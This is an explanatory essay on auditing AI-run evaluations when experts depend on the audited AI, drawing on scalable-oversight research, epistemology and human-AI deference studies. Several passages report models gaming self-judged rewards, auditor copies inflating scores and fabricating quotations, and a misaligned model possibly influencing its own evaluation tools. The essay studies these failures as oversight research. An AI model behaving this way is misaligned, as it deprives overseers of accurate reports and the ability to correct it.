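# Auditing high-level AI evaluations when the expert needs help from the AI under audit

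## What is being audited, and why would an expert need AI help to audit it?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge on their own. It has two common definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as using a limited amount of human oversight to align the training of AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Some researchers, including Bridgers, Jain and colleagues in *Human AI complementarity*, call the field amplified oversight. Most of the work is still research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which quotes both definitions, found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

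Researchers have proposed several protocols, such as debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modeling is the most relevant here because it uses an AI to help a person evaluate an AI.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from ordinary, non-recursive reward modeling. A user gives feedback on what an AI agent has done. A second model, the reward model, learns from that feedback to predict what the user would approve of, and the agent then trains to score well by the reward model. This works as long as the user can tell a good outcome from a bad one, but users often can't when judging raw machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem.

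In the recursive version, the user trains a first agent, A(1), with unaided feedback. After that, agent A(k−1) helps the user evaluate what agent A(k) produces, and the user trains A(k) with this assisted feedback. The help can include summarizing a large body of data, supplying background information, interpreting the internals of A(k) or solving a subproblem that the user has separated out. One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and track character development. Each of these tasks is smaller than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them.

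For the scheme to scale, the task of A(k−1) has to be simpler and narrower than the task of A(k), and evaluating an outcome has to be easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluation is easier for "many tasks", but not for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. They think evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to write.

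Jan Leike, the paper's lead author, later defended the assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay about OpenAI's strategy. He argues largely by analogy. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He also cites data from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet reviewing committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. That figure is weaker support than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on 62.5% of them, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. The essay also lists cases where the principle fails or may fail. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and if nobody is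 allowed to run a suspicious piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw hidden in it.

The 2018 paper also mentions briefly that in practice it might make more sense to train all the agents together, and that they may "share model parameters or even be copies of the same agent". The two conditions don't rule this out, because both are about tasks. Summarizing one chapter is easier than evaluating a whole book, but a model that does both brings the same training to each, including any habit of misreading it learned. Leike has since proposed this arrangement as a test. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests using a model "both as our main agent and as an assistant" and seeing whether people, with its help, can find problems in its behavior.

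### The evaluation tree

Somebody has to decide how to divide a large evaluation into smaller ones. Leike and colleagues want the smaller evaluations to cover every aspect of the large one, because training can push an agent in any direction on an aspect that nobody assesses. They leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next.

Such a division naturally forms an *evaluation tree*. Its *root* is one question about an AI's output, which breaks into subquestions, and these break into smaller ones. Each question together with its answer is a *node*, and a node without subquestions is a *leaf*. At every node above the leaves, the AI carrying out the evaluation combines the *subanswers*, the answers directly below it, into an answer to that node's question.

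*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses twenty trees of this shape to test whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. The team worked with an author of each paper to split "the core contributions have been reproduced" into ever smaller requirements, stopping when they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under fifteen minutes. The twenty trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Grading a single attempt still took an expert tens of hours, so the team gave the grading to an AI judge. They compared the judge's grades with those human experts had given, and a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini model scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

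PaperBench needs no judgment during grading above the leaves, because each parent's score is a weighted average of its children's scores, with weights that people set beforehand. Many questions can't be answered by averaging the answers to their subquestions. If four subanswers about a drug are reassuring and the fifth reports liver failure, it would be wrong to average them and call the drug 80% safe.

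In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally about AI-run safety research. Splitting up a hard evaluation still leaves some judgment calls, such as how much a particular experiment should count, and the results that someone then has to recombine often rest on the same assumptions. They consider splitting useful anyway, as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they say it is an open question whether that holds for the research they have in mind.

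### The drug report

Suppose an AI has written a 300-page report that draws on a dozen clinical trials and recommends a new heart drug for patients over 65. An AI then evaluates the report through a tree of questions, with five subquestions per node and three levels below the root. This evaluating AI is the *audited system*. The root question is whether the evidence in the report supports the recommendation. The five questions below it are whether the drug works, whether it is safe, whether the dose is right, whether the trials were sound and whether the recommendation covers the right patients. The safety question has five subquestions, including one about the liver, and the liver question has five leaves.

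That makes 125 leaves and 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 higher nodes, or 156 nodes in all. The size is realistic, since *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, divides 7 broad dimensions into 25 narrower ones, then 46, and finally 101 scoring items.

In an *expert audit*, a qualified person checks the audited system's answers at a sample of the nodes. A *flaw* is an error in a node's answer that an ideal audit would report, and an audit that reports no flaw is a *pass*. The expert is auditing the evaluation, not the drug or the report itself, but will often have to go back to the report and the trials to judge the evaluation.

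An auditor who cares about the high-level answers has to pick high nodes on purpose. Twenty nodes drawn at random from the 156 would include about sixteen leaves and four higher nodes, and 87% of such samples would miss the root, which holds the answer a hospital would act on.

A leaf is easy to audit. At one leaf, the question is whether the report gives the correct share of patients with raised liver enzymes in the largest trial, and the audited system has answered yes. The report's figure is 3.4%. The expert opens the trial's table, finds 14 patients out of 412, and calculates the same percentage. This takes a few minutes without AI help, and the result doesn't depend on whether the audited system is competent or honest.

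The expert has just done a *full verification*, which means checking a node's answer against the source material or the world without taking any subanswer on trust. For nodes above the leaves, a *conditional check* takes less work. The expert assumes the subanswers are true and judges only whether the node's answer follows from them.

Suppose the answers at the leaves under the liver question include that the enzyme figure is correct and that the longest trial ran for twelve weeks. Suppose the audited system concludes from them that the report shows the drug is safe for the liver over years of use. A conditional check catches this error, since twelve weeks of data cannot support a claim about years. It would not catch a wrong enzyme figure, because it takes the figure as given. Full verification of the liver node would catch both errors, but it would require going back to the trials for everything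 the node depends on. A leaf has no subanswers, so it can only be checked by full verification.

At the root, the audited system has answered that the evidence supports the recommendation. An expert who spent fifteen minutes on each of the 125 leaves, PaperBench's maximum, would need just over 31 hours and would still have to judge all 31 higher answers. Time is the easier obstacle to overcome, because money can pay for more experts.

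Breadth of expertise is harder to get. A cardiologist who reads survival curves fluently may be unable to judge a model of how the body clears the drug, or a statistical correction for patients who dropped out, and the root evaluation depends on all of these. A panel of specialists could cover the fields, but someone would then have to weigh the statistician's doubts against the toxicologist's reassurance.

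Lack of skill is the worst obstacle, because hiring may not help at all. Bowkis and colleagues describe tasks with no clear criteria for success, where human judgment is systematically flawed. A larger panel with the same bias will reach the same wrong answer with more confidence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between two ways human supervision breaks down, which are when an agent works faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise.

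A conditional check at the root looks more manageable, since the five subanswers and the conclusion fit on one page, but the expert still has to judge how much a modest survival benefit should count against a rare liver injury. The expert also has to notice if a subquestion is missing, such as one about interactions with other heart drugs.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes a harder case, in which an AI predicts biological processes well enough to design a new drug but cannot explain why the drug works. Human trials would not detect very slow side effects. Even with an equally capable assistant, people could not tell whether the drug was safe, and Leike accepts that recursive reward modeling would work poorly there. In the parallel case of code based on an intuition the model cannot support with evidence, Leike says the assistant can point out that the evidence is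 missing, and people should then discard the code even if it would have worked. The same rule is sensible for an auditor, who would also have to reject some correct answers.

### Where the help could come from

An expert who is stuck at the root will want an *assistant*, an AI that helps carry out the audit. The most convenient choice is the audited system itself, because it has already processed the report and may well be the most capable model available.

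Developers already do something like this informally. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the testing and safety document released with the model) that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure and analyze results under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it. It judged the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6, partly because it thought its training methods unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals and partly because it had found no evidence of such goals in the model. But finding no evidence is less reassuring if the model helped with the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment" in its alignment chapter.

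An earlier version of the audited system comes closest to A(k−1) in the original scheme. It will usually be weaker than the audited system, but it is still likely to share data and training methods with it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about a whole model family. The AI evaluators in that assessment came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

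The expert can get more independent help from a separately trained model, ideally one from another developer. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 splits research topics into trees of subquestions and merges selected leaves into a single question with grading criteria. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then audits each result, including whether the merge was faithful to the subquestions.

The help need not come from a language model. A proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof, has no opinions, so it cannot share the audited system's. But it can only check what someone has put into formal terms. A script could recompute the 3.4%, but it could not decide how much liver risk a heart patient should accept. The expert can also work without help and judge the root from the page of subanswers alone.

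## When does help from the audited AI make an audit worthless, and when only weaker?

An expert's assistant can depend on the audited system in three ways. It may be the audited system itself, perhaps a second copy running in a fresh conversation (*identity*). It may be a different model that learned from similar data by similar methods and so tends to make the same errors (*shared training*). Or its training may have rewarded it for approving answers like the ones it now helps to audit (*rewarded approval*).

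An assistant can share the audited AI's errors or be biased toward approving its answers, and either problem can occur without the other. A model from another developer could have learned the same outdated claim about liver injury from the same textbooks. A developer could also train an unrelated model on thousands of old audits in which experts nearly always accepted the answer. That model would approve answers by default, even if it had nothing else in common with the audited AI.

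Identity alone doesn't make an audit worthless, though it looks like the worst of the three. Suppose the audited system accidentally took a figure from the wrong row of a long table. A second copy will probably read the right row and report the flaw. But if the audited system has learned that liver injury always appears within twelve weeks, every copy has learned that too, and none will object when a twelve-week trial becomes the basis for calling the drug safe for years. This is a *shared blind spot*, a kind of flaw that the audited system makes and the assistant misses for the same reason.

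In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call the general problem a potential "dependency trap". People want AI to help in areas where their own judgment is weak, but they need that same judgment to be confident in the AI. Philosophers have long debated a closely related problem.

### Checking a source by its own word

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it was ridiculous to use reason to show that reason is reliable. He compared it to asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

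Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how we might check that sense perception is reliable. Someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the window, and a second person checks by looking. If 97% of a large sample of such beliefs turn out true, that seems to be good evidence that perception is reliable, but every check relied on perception. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at the photographs. Alston calls the argument *epistemically circular*. Unlike "p, therefore p", it doesn't include its conclusion among its premises, but anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on the conclusion in practice.

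An example from Jonathan Vogel (2000) illustrates the problem. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), she reads the gauge each day for ten days, believes the reading, and notes that it matches the level in the tank. After ten matches she is convinced that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank any other way. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and most agree that something is wrong with it.

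An auditor can bootstrap without noticing. Suppose the expert takes twenty high nodes of the drug evaluation, asks the audited system whether each answer holds up, and gets a yes every time. If the expert records this as "twenty out of twenty correct", they repeat Roxanne's procedure. The equivalent of the dipstick here would be something like the trial table that the expert opened to check the enzyme figure.

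Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that theory, Roxanne's conclusion is justified as long as the gauge happens to work. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. They can use the source to build up its own good record and so learn too easily that it is reliable. Requiring them to know that the source is reliable first would prevent this, but that looks impossible for the most basic human sources, since any check on perception uses either perception or another source that needs a check in turn.

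Several philosophers therefore accept some self-support. James Van Cleve argues that the alternative is skepticism. Alston holds that if people may trust their senses when they have no reason not to, the goldfinch record can justify believing that perception is reliable, although it can't convince anyone who truly doubts this. Crispin Wright thinks people are entitled to trust such sources without evidence, because no inquiry could start otherwise.

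These replies don't help an auditor much. They defend sources that nobody can check independently, but an expert can check an AI system independently, at least at the leaves. They also work best for people with no particular doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Michael Bergmann, explains that someone who doubts a source or has suspended judgment about it can't restore trust by reasoning from that same source, and an auditor ought to start by suspending judgment. Alston himself later pointed out that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a record compiled by gazing will show that it is, and that this doesn't distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

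Barnett thinks Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed the gauge without any prior reason to think it reliable. Using the gauge to check its own reliability was a special case of that mistake. If Barnett is right, an expert still faces the problem when she asks the audited system for background on liver pharmacology instead of asking "Is your answer correct?" The background counts as evidence only if she has some independent reason to trust the system on pharmacology.

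An investigation that could not have undermined a claim cannot support it either. This diagnosis, from Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, is the one that carries over best to audits. In Titelbaum's example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if there were any and with convincing inventions if there weren't. The stories will be persuasive either way, so they give the king no evidence, even if every one of them is true. Roxanne's log has the same defect, because she could have predicted before the first reading that she would record a match.

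Before starting, an auditor can ask whether a wrong answer could fail the audit. Some audits can catch certain kinds of error but not others. Barnett describes an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor, Raymond, asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" Barnett is right that a yes doesn't justify Raymond in believing he has met a knight, but it carries a little information. Knights and knaves both say yes, while a fool says no half the time. If Raymond began by thinking all three equally likely, a yes raises the chance of a knight from 33% to 40%. If he keeps asking and always hears yes, he can eventually rule out a fool, and the chance of a knight climbs toward 50%, but no higher, because a knave also says yes every time.

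Alvin Goldman's work on perception suggests the same contrast. Randomly unreliable eyesight would soon produce contradictions that expose it, whereas systematically unreliable eyesight might never do so. A second look can catch an AI system's slips, which are like the fool's answers, but may miss a shared blind spot, which is like the knave's.

### What a pass is worth

Let *h* be the share of flaws that lie in the shared blind spot, and let *m* be the miss rate on the rest. The audit passes every flaw in the blind spot and a fraction *m* of the others, so the probability of a pass, given that the answer has a flaw, is

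P(pass | flaw) = h + (1 − h)m

The formula assumes that at a node too hard to judge unaided, the expert doesn't catch what the assistant overlooks.

Suppose the answer at the drug report's safety node has a 10% chance of being flawed. The audit misses 20% of the flaws outside the blind spot and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound answers. Among 1,000 nodes like this one, 100 have flawed answers and 900 have sound ones, of which 855 pass.

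If there is no shared blind spot, 20 of the flawed answers pass as well, so an answer that passes has a 20 in 875 chance (2.3%) of being flawed. If half of the flaws lie in the blind spot, all 50 of those pass along with 10 of the others, and the chance rises to 60 in 915 (6.6%). If every flaw lies in the blind spot, all 100 pass and the chance is 10.5%.

In the last case the audit is worthless. The figure is slightly above the original 10% only because of the assumption that sound answers sometimes set off false alarms and blind-spot flaws never do. If both set off irrelevant alarms equally often, a pass would leave the chance at exactly 10%. At *h* = 0.5 the audit is weaker but still useful, since it removes about a third of the risk. With these error rates, a pass provides no information at about *h* = 0.94, because a flawed answer is then as likely to pass as a sound one.

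Rewarding the assistant for approval can do the same damage, even without any shared error. An assistant that approves everything has m = 1, and its approval provides no evidence even if h = 0.

An expert who isn't satisfied with one pass might repeat the audit with the same assistant. If misses outside the blind spot are independent from run to run, which is a generous assumption, a flaw gets through *n* runs with probability h + (1 − h)mⁿ. More runs shrink the second term toward zero but don't change *h*. The table gives the remaining chance of a flaw, assuming the assistant repeats its false alarms, so a sound answer still has a 95% chance of passing every run.

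| Share of flaws in the blind spot | One pass | Two passes | Three passes | Any number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | approaches 0% |
| h = 0.1 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% | never below 1.2% |
| h = 0.5 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 5.6% | never below 5.5% |
| h = 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

After a few passes, even a small blind spot matters more than anything else. Without one, three passes bring the chance of a flaw down to about one in a thousand. If the blind spot covers only a tenth of the flaws, the chance after three passes is more than ten times as high.

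A more capable assistant isn't always the better choice either. Suppose a careless assistant misses half of all flaws at random, while a more capable one always misses the same half and catches the rest. One pass from either leaves a 5.5% chance of a flaw. A second pass from the careless assistant cuts this to 2.8%, but a second pass from the more capable one leaves it at 5.5% because it misses the same flaws again.

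*h* is harder to estimate than *m*. An expert can estimate *m* by planting known flaws and counting the misses, but this doesn't work for *h*, because nobody can plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of. The audit's own results don't help either, because the audit passes flaws in the blind spot just as it passes sound answers.

### When verdicts become training data

So far *h* has been fixed, but it can grow if the developer trains the audited system on audit verdicts, rewarding answers that pass and penalizing answers with a reported flaw. This training makes visible flaws rarer, but an answer with a flaw in the blind spot still earns the same reward as a sound answer.

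In the example of 1,000 nodes with 50 flaws in the blind spot and 50 outside it, the system improves if training on the audit's results removes 40 of the flaws outside the blind spot and none inside it. The total falls from 100 flaws to 60, but *h* rises from 50% to 83% because 50 of the remaining 60 flaws are in the blind spot. A pass now lowers the chance of a flaw only from 6% to 5.5%, so the audit has helped improve the system but lost most of its value as a test.

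Training could also push the system toward flaws in the blind spot, since those aren't penalized. If 40 new blind-spot flaws replace the 40 visible ones, there are still 100 flaws, *h* is 90%, and the chance of a flaw after a pass is 9.7%. The pass rate would rise from 91.5% before training to 94.5% in the first scenario and 94.7% in the second, so a developer could not tell from the pass rate which had happened.

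Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced something close to the bad scenario. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school math problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model then judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and training favored the answers it accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, and the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 65% to 91%. True accuracy, which Zhou measured with a hidden answer key not used in training, stayed at about 20%.

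The verdicts became much less informative after training. Before training, a pass raised the chance that an answer was right from 21% to about 28%. Afterward, it raised the chance only from 20% to about 21%. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, the judge's pass rate did not drift away from the actual share of right answers, so the drift came from using the judge's verdicts as reward. The new errors extended beyond one model. A panel of judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%, even though a pass required a unanimous vote.

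The effect was much smaller when the model could reason. It then got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 percentage points after training. Zhou shows that this gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so the maximum gap shrinks as accuracy rises. But the judge still passed 54% of the wrong answers that remained. In a repeat with Google's Gemma model, the inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

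Zhou's experiment also gives the best evidence that a check can work even when the checker is the same model as the one being checked. When the Qwen model had to solve each problem without seeing the answer under review, and accept that answer only if it matched its own, it passed about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones. Showing it the answer did no harm as long as it had to commit to its own first. When it was merely told to recompute the result, it still passed 72% of the wrong answers.

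This was a favorable case, though, because the model solved 93% of the problems as a judge, so it could avoid most of the errors by working the problem out. A model that has learned something false about liver injury would reach the same false answer again. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, which a question like "Does the evidence support recommending this drug?" doesn't have.

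### A copy that audits the judge

In Zhou's experiment a model judged its own answers. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) had a model audit its own judging. The model reads an answer and a list of criteria, explains its reasoning, and marks each criterion YES or NO. A copy of the model then audits that reasoning, and the copy's verdict is the only reward. The copy receives the judge's new weights after every training step, so any change in the judge also changes its auditor.

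In one version the copy also answered YES or NO, once for each criterion the judge had assessed. The average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy stayed at 73%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Any update that makes the judge more likely to write YES about an answer also makes the copy more likely to write YES about the judge. They removed the shortcut by having the copy give one overall score from 0 to 4, after which reward and accuracy rose together.

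After training with audits by an exact copy of itself, a 9-billion-parameter judge improved from 82.5% to 85.9% accuracy on a medical benchmark that was not used in training. The copy's audits evidently carried some information, presumably because the judge often made errors that the model could recognize on a second look. Training with the copy also worked better than training with a fixed version of the original model. Compared with training with a larger model from the same family, it gave better medical results but worse results on two other outside benchmarks.

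By the end of the run, medical accuracy had fallen back to 82.9%. The copy also became a worse auditor after step 130. The share of its scores that matched the correct score had risen from 21.5% to 48.2% by that step, but it dropped to 36.0% by step 200. Copies from late in the run gave mediocre reasoning a 3 or a 4, and occasionally made up quotations to justify a high score.

Liu and colleagues argue that learning without an outside anchor is "inherently bounded". The reward isn't tied to the truth, so training helps only while the copy can still tell better reasoning from worse, and further training can weaken that ability. The argument is plausible, but their evidence for a general limit is weaker than the phrase suggests. The decline is clear in the 9-billion-parameter model and mild in Gemma. In a 27-billion-parameter model, which they trained for only 75 steps, most scores barely fell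 and one was still rising at the end.

Their method does have an outside check, a set of 100 examples with human-verified labels. The labels never enter the reward, but they determine when training should stop. The warning came from grading the copy's scores against these labels. Grading the judge against them wasn't enough, because its accuracy on those examples was still rising slowly at step 200, well after its results elsewhere had started to fall. A developer who trains on audit verdicts would likewise need to keep checking the assistant against human-verified answers, and to keep those answers out of the training.

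## Does AI help make human evaluators more accurate or only more deferential?

The formula for a passed audit assumes that an expert who can't judge a node alone catches only what the assistant catches. But the expert might do better, by spotting a flaw the assistant missed, or worse, by believing the audited system despite good reasons to doubt it.

Two biases make deference likely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to seek and favor information that fits one's existing beliefs. In an audit, automation bias could lead an expert to trust the system from the start, and confirmation bias could preserve that trust through hours of checking.

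Evaluators can become more accurate just by deferring to the AI. Someone who would score 55% alone will score 75% by accepting every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time, but they will be no use as an auditor. Scoring higher than the AI does alone, or doing well on the questions it gets wrong, is better evidence that evaluators are using their own judgment.

### Checking GPT-4 with GPT-4's own suggestions

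The second of two studies by Recchia and colleagues comes closest to testing an audit in which the audited system is also the assistant. The researchers hired 106 freelancers and gave each 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

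About half of the participants, chosen at random, also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a sentence about crying at a funeral, GPT-4 had picked the translation with the word *klaku*, and its first two suggestions were to look up *klaku* and *krixa*, the word in the rival translation. These suggestions were sensible, and participants could follow them without trusting GPT-4 because the meanings would come from a dictionary.

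The suggestions didn't make participants more accurate. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups scored slightly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer. The suggestions made people somewhat less willing to accept GPT-4's correct answers, but no less willing to accept its wrong ones.

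Weak suggestions may be part of the reason. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert, although every wrong answer came with at least one that pointed in a useful direction. A newer model could probably write better suggestions.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A participant who found support for any one of GPT-4's claims may have counted it as support for the whole answer. An auditor of the drug report could make the same mistake by confirming the liver enzyme figure and becoming more confident that the drug is safe. But questions that mislead GPT-4 may also mislead people using a search engine, and the study can't separate this explanation from confirmation bias.

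Ten more people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who saw the answer without the suggestions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Deference to GPT-4 would produce the narrower spread among people who saw its answer, because people who follow the same source get similar scores, but ten people are too few to be sure.

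Independent judgment can be valuable even when it doesn't raise accuracy. Suppose an evaluator who is right 73% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time answer two-option questions separately, and their errors are independent. They will agree on about 62% of the questions, and 89% of those shared answers will be right. Where they disagree, the AI is right only slightly more than half the time, so the evaluator knows which answers need another look. An evaluator who defers to the AI loses this information, because they agree with it even when it is wrong.

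In the first study, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, without access to outside sources. The model's direct answer was right for three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still significantly below the model's 75%. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong, in an unplanned analysis.

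In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model had given a wrong one. In 20 of these, the model simply switched to the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs are consistent. A shared blind spot could involve such consistent false beliefs.

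Few participants in either study had relevant expertise. A surgeon might have made much better use of GPT-4's suggestions about surgery, but probably not of its suggestions about contract law.

### What the evaluator already knows

An earlier experiment was much more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chat model. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at best, and people with the model scored 75%. On QuALITY, which tests understanding of long stories, people scored 49% alone, the model scored 67% at best, and people with the model scored 77%. Participants had only five minutes to read a story of about 5,000 words and answer each question.

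Pure deference couldn't have produced these scores, but the experiment was small and favorable to the participants. On each of the two tasks, the researchers excluded the best of the five participants because that person outperformed the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real auditor would not. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, and they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. The researchers noticed that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible.

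Recchia and colleagues later reanalyzed the conversations. On MMLU, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly, and the same was true in a replication. This suggested that people might have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, without evaluating its arguments. The pattern isn't strong evidence by itself, because people naturally ask more about harder questions. It also didn't appear on QuALITY.

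By a rough calculation, this strategy could explain the whole MMLU result. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, which gives them the observed 57% without help. The model also scored 57% when asked directly. If people keep the answers they know and accept the model's answer on everything else, they will score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. This assumes that the model does as well on the questions people don't know as on the others, which is probably too optimistic.

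The advantage shrinks as models improve. If people know a share *k* of the answers and the model is right on a share *m* of all questions, the strategy beats the model alone by k(1 − m). With *k* at 43%, that is 18 percentage points for a model that scores 57%, but 2 points for one that scores 95%. Those 2 points would disappear if people were wrong about 5% of the answers they thought they knew.

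Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found little to gain from combining laypeople's answers with those of a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority of the human raters on 50%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident each side was gave 69.3% accuracy, a difference from the model alone that is too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. Experts would presumably add more than laypeople, but the strongest models are also much more capable than GPT-5-mini.

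### Access to the source

Some participants in the QuALITY experiment asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. This helped them find evidence, and they could confirm it was there without knowing more than the model.

Bridgers and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and did worse than people. When it reached the right verdict, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When it reached the wrong verdict, seeing this evidence did not make people less accurate (64%, compared with 62% without help).

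Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy further, to 86%, when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out. Warnings in the interface that the fact-checker could be mistaken didn't prevent this.

With more practice, the workers' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%, and even the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the verdict and confidence along with everything else now lowered their accuracy overall. An expert auditor may be more like these practiced workers than the beginners, so help that works in a short trial with novices could be useless or harmful in a real audit.

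*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found clearer benefits, even though its assistant did give verdicts. The assistant is designed for courts reviewing debt claims when the defendant hasn't responded. It states whether a claim meets each legal requirement and links to the relevant passage in the case files, which average about 55 pages. In a randomized experiment with 66 law students, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by about 26%.

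Students' accuracy improved most when they had to search many pages for specific facts. It rose from 86% to 95% on whether the documents supported the claimed balance, but only from 90% to 91% on whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, which students could check by comparing two known documents.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When students with the assistant rejected a claim over the date of the last payment, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 41% for students without it. Students with the assistant caught 97% of the claims that were defective on this requirement, compared with 91% for students without it, a difference of only two cases. Fewer false alarms save time and money, but they don't make an audit much better at finding flaws.

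Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. Their reliance on the assistant may have done less harm than the crowd workers' reliance on the fact-checker because the assistant's verdicts were far more accurate, at 87% to 98% depending on the requirement, and because students could check a highlighted passage in seconds. A verdict on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks is much harder to check, since no single passage settles the question.

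### Seeing the verdict before judging

An auditor can't entirely avoid seeing the audited system's answer, because the audit has to assess it. Recchia and colleagues point out that even hiding the answer may not prevent deference, since evaluators who can guess what a model's answer would be may already lean toward believing it. But an expert can at least answer the question before seeing the system's answer.

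*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studies an AI system that scores teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and use of examples. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that were at least two points off on a five-point scale.

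The experts caught 44% of these 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off. An audit with these rates would be weak. If one in ten of the AI's answers were flawed, an answer that passed the audit would still have a 6.5% chance of being flawed. Real errors could also be harder to catch, because the researchers kept only planted errors that people could verify from the video.

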